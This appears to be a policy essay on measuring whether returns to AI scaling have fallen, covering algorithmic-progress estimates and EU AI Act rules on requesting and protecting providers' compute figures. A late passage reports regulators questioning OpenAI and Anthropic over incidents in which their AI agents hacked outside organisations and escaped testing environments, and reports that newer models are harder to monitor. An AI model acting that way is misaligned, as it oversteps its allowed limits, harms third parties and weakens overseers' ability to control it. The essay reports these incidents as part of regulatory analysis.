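OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU test, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the pair to illustrate algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Researchers often treat this progress as a multiplier on compute. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer with 10^25 FLOP can get a result that previously took 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

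This multiplier can completely hide a fall in returns. Suppose the exponent halves from 0.178 to 0.089 while algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year. Over two years a company increases its compute tenfold, and its methods become nine times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 90-fold. The reducible loss falls to

90^(−0.089) ≈ 0.67

of its earlier value. An analyst who knew only that compute had grown tenfold would calculate an exponent of 0.17, almost exactly what the Chinchilla formula predicts, and conclude that nothing had changed.

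The mistake here is to compare a company that keeps improving its methods with a formula fitted to models that all used the same method. It would be better to compare the company with its own past. If A is the growth in efficiency over a period and C is the growth in compute, then

apparent exponent = true exponent × (1 + log A / log C).

| Two-year period | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | True exponent | Apparent exponent |
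|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10-fold | 9-fold | 0.178 | 0.35 |
| Returns halve | 10-fold | 9-fold | 0.089 | 0.17 |
| Returns halve and methods improve faster | 10-fold | 800-fold | 0.089 | 0.35 |
| Returns stay the same and compute grows more slowly | 3.2-fold | 9-fold | 0.178 | 0.52 |

The comparison therefore still works if algorithmic progress is stable and compute grows at the same rate in both periods. The apparent exponent is then too high by the same factor in both, so halved returns appear as a drop from 0.35 to 0.17. If progress speeds up from 3-fold to 28-fold a year, the drop disappears. If the only change is that the company increases its compute more slowly, its returns seem to rise by half, because the same improvement in methods accompanies a smaller increase in compute.

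There is little reason to expect stability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year and efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year. At those rates, better methods supply 30 to 53 per cent of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), so even a modest change in the pace of improvement would affect the result. Reasoning models changed how companies use compute in 2024, and the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 may reflect another change of pace.

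The AI Office could instead try to subtract algorithmic progress, but it would have to choose among very different estimates. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability.

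The next table applies each estimate to the company whose apparent exponent was 0.17 after two years.

| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | True exponent | Fall from 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 0.124 | 30% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 0.089 | 50% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 0.068 | 62% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 0.058 | 67% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.038 | 79% |

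The same records could thus mean that returns had fallen by a third or by four-fifths. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. For example, catching up with an existing model is easier than extending the frontier, and a figure that excludes better data will be lower than one that includes it. Using only estimates that suit a test of pretraining loss would help, but most of the estimates measure benchmark performance or prices.

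The estimates also depend on the return to compute, which is the quantity the AI Office wants to test. Ho and colleagues first assume a return to compute, use it to work out how much of the rise in capability came from compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Their estimate of progress is 4-fold a year with the slope of the Llama 2 family and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's lower slope. An analyst who then used one of these figures to work out the return to compute would be reasoning in a circle.

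Many estimates also assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's argument that dropping this assumption could make one of Epoch's own estimates up to nine times slower.

Some improvements also change the slope. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained older and newer designs at several scales. According to Epoch AI's summary of one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend is a power law, the Transformer's exponent is about 1.4 times the LSTM's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, in estimates from such experiments, only 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent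 of scale.

These experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP, so it is very uncertain whether their results apply to a model trained with 10^26. But if the pattern holds, the multiplier is a poor description. A developer that adopts a design with a steeper slope gets most of the benefit only by training larger models, so it makes little sense to credit either the design or the scale alone.

A company could measure the two effects much better than an outsider. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how, using invented numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The company then trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, and finds that matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10^25.

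The smaller model shows that the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. With the new methods, tripling the compute raised the equivalent amount under the old methods from 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, a fourfold increase. In this example, the exponent that measures returns to scale has therefore grown by a factor of log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. Davidson devised the comparison to judge whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, but a test of returns to scale needs it too. The smaller model is a research run that the company would probably never release, so it wouldn't have a Form.

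### Four claims about falling returns

The claim that scaling is bringing smaller returns can mean several things, and the Form is more useful for testing some of them than others.

| Claim | Useful fields | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to pretraining have fallen | Parameters, data points, training compute | Loss of the base model, pretraining's share of the compute |
| Benchmark gains per tenfold increase in compute have shrunk | Training compute | Scores, compute used to answer |
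| Gains have moved to reinforcement learning | Training compute, if the provider updates it | Compute for each stage, results before and after |
| Developers have run out of data | Data points, parameters | Passes over the data, synthetic share, unused text |

**Pretraining.** The Form has a single field for training compute, with no breakdown by stage. Suppose a company records 10^25 FLOP for one model and 10^26 for the next, and reinforcement learning took 5 per cent of the first total and 40 per cent of the second. Pretraining compute has then grown only 6.3-fold. If the true exponent is still 0.178, the reducible loss falls by 28 per cent. An analyst who assumed that pretraining compute had grown tenfold would expect a fall of 34 per cent, so they would calculate an exponent of 0.14, and returns to pretraining would seem to have fallen by a fifth.

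The AI Office could get around this by estimating pretraining compute as six times the active parameters times the number of pretraining tokens, if the provider's data figure counts every pass and leaves out later stages. If it also had each base model's loss, it could test this claim reasonably well, though it would still have to allow for better methods.

For benchmarks, the AI Office has the input and can look up the scores, but it would first have to correct them for saturation. Mertens and colleagues do this by using the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score, ln(score / (1 − score)). In their data, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent.

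Their study can't settle whether returns have fallen, because its main equation has a single slope for the whole period. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, which suggests that scale mattered a great deal up to early 2025. To find out whether scale was starting to matter less, researchers would have to let the slope differ between periods and check whether it was lower in the later one. The AI Office's figures would be useful because this test needs accurate compute data for the newest closed models.

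Noisy scores also make it hard to detect a break in a trend. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting when capabilities accelerate, and it wrongly reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. A search for a slowdown in the same data would probably be similarly error-prone.

**Reinforcement learning.** GPT-5 shows how a shift between training stages can make a chart of total compute hard to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling post-training, which brought large gains while still using a small part of the total. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the frontier advances in a year. A chart of capability against total compute would show that the newer model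 was better and used less compute, but not why.

Signatories keep earlier versions of their documentation, so the AI Office could compare the compute added in each update with the change in benchmark scores. This could partly make up for the missing split, but it wouldn't show how much reinforcement learning the provider had done before release.

To show that gains had moved, the AI Office would need the base model's loss and the finished model's capability score, as well as a precise split. The loss would show how much pretraining had contributed. Ivanov could get the loss and the score for open-weight models, but for closed models the Office would need access to the base versions.

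**Running out of data.** The Form's separate fields for parameters and data are most useful here. Take a dense model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and suppose that its developer can find no more text. It spends all its additional compute on a larger model. With the corrected formula:

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted reducible loss | Exponent for this tenfold increase in compute |
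|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.064 | – |
| 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.046 | 0.14 |
| 100 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.038 | 0.08 |

By the second step, returns to compute have more than halved, although the scaling law still holds exactly. The AI Office could see from the data field that the token count had stayed at 15 trillion, and check whether the loss matched the formula's prediction for those inputs.

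The AI Office still couldn't tell whether a developer had run short of data or chosen not to use more, and improvements in data quality would make this harder. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a blog post by Beren Millidge, argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. It cites two data-labelling companies that each earn roughly $1 billion a year. If he is right, a developer could respond to a shortage by replacing ordinary web text with less but better material. Its data volume would stay flat while its loss kept falling, and the AI Office might attribute the improvement to better algorithms.

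### The strongest feasible test

The best available test would combine one company's published loss series with the compute figures in its confidential documentation, producing the plot that Raschka asked for. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because its losses were all measured on the same sample of code, and errors in its compute figures will partly cancel if it calculated them all the same way.

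Two of the losses show how much the compute figures could add. GPT-4o's loss is 0.904 and GPT-4.5's is 0.876. A later OpenAI model reached 0.76, so the floor for this text can't be higher than that. With the floor at 0.76, the reducible loss fell from 0.144 to 0.116, or by 19 per cent. A lower floor would make the percentage smaller. At an exponent of 0.178, a 19 per cent fall takes 3.4 times the compute.

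If OpenAI's records showed that GPT-4.5's pretraining took three times as much compute as GPT-4o's, its returns would be compatible with the Chinchilla rate. If they showed a tenfold increase, the exponent would be at most 0.094, about half that rate. The AI Office could draw this conclusion without knowing the floor, and the 30 per cent margin is too small to account for the difference between the two cases.

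The conclusion would have weaknesses. DeepMind's exponent comes from small models and ordinary text, and code may follow a different one, so OpenAI's own earlier scaling curve would be a better standard. An older training recipe that included less code might have levelled off above 0.76 at any scale, and then the calculation would understate the returns to that recipe. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

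Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with the largest gains between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If these later models came from new pretraining runs, OpenAI has had to document them from their release, so their figures should already be on file. The models from the slow period before them either predate the duties or may share a pretraining run with a model that does, so their figures may not be complete until August 2027.

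With both periods documented, the AI Office could match each base model to its record, remove the compute used after pretraining, and compare how much loss fell per tenfold increase in compute before and after early 2026. This would directly test whether OpenAI was getting more or less from its pretraining compute than before. The result would reflect both scale and better methods, so a larger fall after early 2026 wouldn't prove that scaling itself had become more productive. A smaller fall would be more informative, because it would mean that returns to scale had dropped, that methods were improving more slowly, or that OpenAI was increasing its compute faster.

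To tell these apart, the AI Office would need results like those in Davidson's example, from smaller models that OpenAI trained with each generation of methods. OpenAI probably has these results, since companies use small training runs to plan large ones, but neither the Form nor the published chart includes them.

Kaplan has published a similar loss curve for Anthropic, so the AI Office could repeat the test there without comparing the two companies' losses. If returns fell at both companies once their models passed a similar amount of compute, that would point to a general limit. A fall at only one would more likely come from that company's data, methods or mistakes.

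## Who may see the figures and for what purpose

The AI Office can compare OpenAI's published losses with the company's compute figures only if it has asked for those figures. Until then, the only scaling figure providers must send the Office is the compute estimate they include when notifying it of a systemic-risk model.

### How the Commission can ask

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they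 submit.

The maximum fine is the same as for an inadequate training summary, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The limit is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct. A provider that estimated its compute carefully but was 25 per cent off would therefore have a good defence, much stronger than that of a provider that left out its reinforcement learning without saying so.

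The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel has to justify the request, and the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for its tasks. Article 91 says these tasks are "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out who may sit on the panel. The tasks are in Article 68(3), so the reference is probably a drafting error. A provider could use the error to contest a request, though a court would be unlikely to accept a reading that left the power with no effect.

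In the Form, Oliver and Bommasani add a stricter condition, that the AI Office request only items "strictly necessary" for its tasks under the Act at the time of the request. Article 91 seems to require necessity only for additional information, not for the documentation itself. But Article 78(2) lets authorities request only data strictly necessary for exercising their powers, so the Form's condition has a basis in the Act. The AI Office should therefore have a reason for each item it requests.

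National authorities have less freedom because they may obtain items from the Form only for their supervisory tasks, mainly to check a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another's model. An authority could not collect compute figures just to follow the pace of AI progress.

The AI Office may already have some figures that it never formally requested. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page says the Office turns first to "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Office has held these talks since 2025 and has received information through them. It uses its formal powers when the talks aren't enough. The Commission hasn't disclosed whether the information included training compute.

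### Whether a study of returns to scale would be lawful

Article 91 doesn't mention research, so the Commission would need to connect a study of returns to scale to one of its tasks under the Act. The most suitable task is its duty to keep the compute threshold up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

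The threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, so the Commission can't set it well without knowing how the two are related. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take only 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026. A threshold meant to catch models with that capability would have to fall ninefold. If extra compute had almost stopped improving models, raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt many models that were nearly as capable as those above it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* reported in February 2025 that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds.

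The Commission can't get a clear rate of algorithmic progress from published research. The estimates discussed earlier range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, or from 2.6-fold to 3,600-fold over two years. Some of that spread comes from measuring different things, but the Commission could still reasonably argue that it needs the companies' own figures.

The scientific panel offers the most promising legal route. Its tasks under Article 68(3), which Hannes Snellman reproduces, include advising on the classification of systemic-risk models and contributing to methods for evaluating capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 151* page adds that the panel should support the AI Office's "monitoring activities". A recital can help a court interpret a power but can't create one. A request from the panel could also cover the base model's loss, which the Form doesn't include, if the panel needed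 that figure for its tasks.

The Commission's ordinary power to request information is harder to use for comparing models from different companies, because its purpose is to assess a particular provider's compliance. Suppose a company reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but its model performs like others that took 5 × 10^25. To investigate, the AI Office would want the compute figures for comparable models from other companies. Those companies could object that their figures were not needed to assess their own compliance.

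Even a request from the panel could fail the necessity test if it asked for too much precision. The current threshold and the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommend are both powers of ten, so a provider could argue that the order of magnitude it records for national authorities is enough to choose between the two. The Commission's best reply would be that it has to know how fast the appropriate threshold is moving, which it can't work out from orders of magnitude.

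Proportionality is easier to satisfy. Providers have already documented their parameters, data points and compute, so sending three numbers for each model would take little work. The main downside for them is the risk of a leak.

The AI Office might also want to reuse figures it obtained for a compliance check. Article 78(2) makes this difficult because it requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Office could therefore lose a long series of figures as it closes each case. But signatories still have their old versions, so the Office could request the figures again for a different purpose.

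No court appears to have ruled on who may see the figures or for what purpose, and legal commentary has focused on confidentiality. The Act's wording would probably allow a study that the panel requested to help it review the threshold, if the study used only the figures needed for that review. It probably would not allow a study meant only to tell the public or investors whether AI progress was slowing.

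### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them.

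Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training content.

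None of these accounts mentions training compute, parameter counts or energy. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) comes closest, reporting that the requests also covered how companies train their models. That could include compute, but it could equally refer to the questions about copyright and training content. The Commission has not published the requests, so a question about compute remains possible.

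The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an early test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

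The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The outcome could affect future scaling studies, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research. If the Commission established that its powers extend to internal testing, it would have a stronger case for requesting information about unreleased models.

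### Verifying the companies' figures

The AI Office would also have to decide whether to believe the figures it received. A November 2026 open letter urged the EU to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. Its supporters included two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter urges verification because the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. It also calls on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

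Compute is harder to check than parameters. If the Commission gained access to a model's weights during an evaluation, it could count the parameters exactly, but the weights don't record how many operations the developer performed to produce them. To check compute, the AI Office would need chip logs, scheduling records or cloud invoices. It could request these as additional information if it needed them to assess compliance, but only from the model's provider, because Article 91 gives it no power over a cloud company that merely rents out the chips.

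Employees could expose false figures that a cross-check would miss. The European Commission says the AI Office has a tool that lets people working with model providers securely report possible violations of the Act. An engineer who knew that their company had left half of its training compute out of the Form could report it there.

Staffing is likely to limit how much the AI Office can verify. According to Agence Europe (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 also have to deal with cyberattacks, loss of control and other serious risks. Checking the compute figures of a few models near the threshold seems feasible, but auditing every training run would take far more people.

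### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Article 78 limits what the Commission can do with the figures it holds. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect confidential business information and trade secrets, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. There is an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. activeMind.legal's *Article 78* shows that the duty also protects inspections, investigations and audits, so the Commission may have its own reasons to keep a file confidential.

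Article 78 doesn't make every entry on the Form secret. The Commission could disclose the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B because Meta has already published it. Article 78 would cover the training compute of a closed OpenAI model, since OpenAI has kept it private and competitors would find it useful. If competitors also had the parameter count, they could estimate what the model costs to run and how much profit OpenAI makes at its current prices. If they had the number of training tokens as well, they could see how OpenAI divides its compute between model size and data, which it may have spent a great deal on experiments to get right.

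According to a commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Article 78 favours companies over regulators because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and companies can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. This concern is more convincing for publication than for the Commission's own access, because Article 91 requires providers to supply the information requested and has no exception for trade secrets. Article 78 governs how the Commission must treat the information afterwards. The commentary also appeared a year before the Commission could enforce these duties, so it could not draw on experience with them.

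Under the implementing regulation on proceedings, the European Commission can require companies to identify which parts of a document they consider confidential, which makes it harder for them to declare a whole Form secret. If a provider marked its release date and published parameter count as trade secrets, its confidentiality claims for more important entries would be less credible.

Representatives of a competitor could see the figures in one situation. If the Commission sends a provider preliminary findings that it has broken the rules, the provider can ask for access to the file. If the Commission had used OpenAI's compute figures to argue that another company had understated its own, a limited number of that company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally see OpenAI's figures without redactions. They could not share the figures with their client or use them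 for anything except the case and related proceedings. Any of them who joined their client or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end would have to inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

Regulators outside the EU could also see the figures. The last paragraph of *Article 78* lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with them where necessary, if an agreement between the two sides guarantees adequate confidentiality. A joint study with another government would therefore be possible in principle, but it would still need a purpose under the Act.

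The case for wider access is that the pace of AI progress affects many people who cannot see the documentation. Governments are planning electricity supply and safety rules around it, and investors are paying for data centres. The companies that hold the evidence also profit from a belief in continued scaling. This case is stronger for the trend than for individual figures, because the public can benefit from knowing whether returns have fallen without knowing exactly how many tokens Anthropic used.

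### Ways to inform outsiders

The simplest option is for companies to publish the figures voluntarily. Measure 1.2 of the Code encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish all or part of their documentation, but a company can satisfy this by considering the idea and rejecting it. DeepSeek and Meta have published detailed figures for some models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, so disclosure is possible. But voluntarily published figures are subject to selection bias, because a company whose returns were falling would have less reason to release them.

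Older figures should be easier to disclose. Competitors can learn little about a company's current methods from the compute figure for a model it replaced two years ago, but researchers can still use that figure to fit a trend. The Code could encourage companies to publish figures after a fixed delay. Researchers would then learn about a slowdown from real data, although they would learn about it late.

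The Commission could instead publish an average of the companies' figures. This works badly with so few companies. No official count of frontier developers exists, but when Euractiv wanted to know whom the Commission had contacted, it asked five companies, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. Even fewer companies have leading closed models.

Suppose the largest models of companies A, B and C took 4, 5 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission publishes only the average, 6 × 10^25.

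| Who reads the average | What they can work out |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The largest model took between 6 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Company A, which knows its own figure | B and C together used 1.4 × 10^26, so the larger of the two used at least 7 × 10^25 |
| Company A, if it also has a good estimate for B | C used about 9 × 10^25 |
| Anyone, if only B releases a new model and the average rises to 8 × 10^25 | B's new model took 6 × 10^25 more than its old one |

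Even a member of the public would know the largest figure to within a factor of three, which is more precise than the order of magnitude that national authorities receive. Including all five companies would widen that range to a factor of five, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the last row, because anyone could still multiply the change in the average by five. The Commission could reduce the risk by publishing once a year, after several companies had released models.

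An average would also be little help in testing returns to scale. It would combine figures from companies with different methods, and it might change only because one company had released a much larger model.

The Form already records parameters as a range and compute as an order of magnitude, so the Commission could ask companies to publish those. This would protect trade secrets fairly well, but a tenfold range is too wide to test a scaling law. Narrower ranges can still be too wide. Suppose each compute range covered a factor of about 3.2, so that two ranges together covered a factor of ten. Two models that were two ranges apart would appear to differ tenfold in compute, but the true difference could be anywhere from 3.2-fold to 32-fold. If returns were unchanged, a researcher could calculate an exponent between 0.09 and 0.27. If they had halved, the result could be between 0.04 and 0.13.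 A researcher who got 0.11 couldn't tell whether returns had halved.

Ratios would be more useful than ranges. To calculate the exponent, a researcher needs to know how many times more compute the newer model used, but does not need either model's total. A company could disclose that its new base model took six times as much pretraining compute as the last one and keep both totals secret. However, anyone who learned one total could use the ratio to calculate the other.

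The Commission could analyse the figures confidentially and publish only its conclusion. It might do this anyway if it changed the threshold, since it would have to explain why. But outsiders could not check the analysis, and the result would depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress that the Commission assumed. The Commission would therefore also need to publish its method and show how the conclusion changed under other assumptions.

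It would also have to be careful about publishing exact results. Suppose it announced that OpenAI's exponent between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was 0.094, assuming a floor of 0.76. OpenAI has published both losses, so anyone could calculate that the company had increased its compute tenfold. A statement that returns were "below the rate in the Chinchilla study" would reveal much less.

Independent experts, such as the panel's members, could check the Commission's analysis without publishing the figures. The duty of confidentiality covers all parties involved in applying the Act, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page. The Commission may appoint panel members directly for evaluations. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can keep the information secure. Providers can object if they think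 an expert isn't independent.

Having several experts analyse the same data separately is probably the best way to get a credible answer while the figures are still sensitive, because the public could see whether the experts agreed. However, the EU's Digital Services Act gives academics a right to apply for access to data from very large online platforms, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Experts could therefore analyse the data only as part of a task the Commission had given them, and a researcher who doubted their conclusion could not repeat the analysis.

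**Access to documents.** Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by the Commission, including the AI Office. It doesn't cover a Form that only the company holds, and the Commission doesn't have to obtain a document to answer a request.

Even if the AI Office had the Form, the Commission would have to refuse access where disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there were an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission would normally consult the company first, and the company would almost certainly object. The applicant might receive a copy with the scaling figures removed. A general interest in whether AI progress is slowing would probably not override these exceptions, because the applicant would have to show why the public needed these particular figures.

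The energy figure may be slightly easier to obtain. Under a separate EU regulation on environmental information, the public interest overrides commercial interests when the information relates to emissions into the environment, though this rule doesn't apply to investigations. An applicant could argue that training energy relates to emissions from power stations, but the link is indirect, and the Commission could reply that megawatt-hours are not emissions. Even a successful applicant might find only "N/A" in the energy entry, and any figure given would be only a rough guide to compute.
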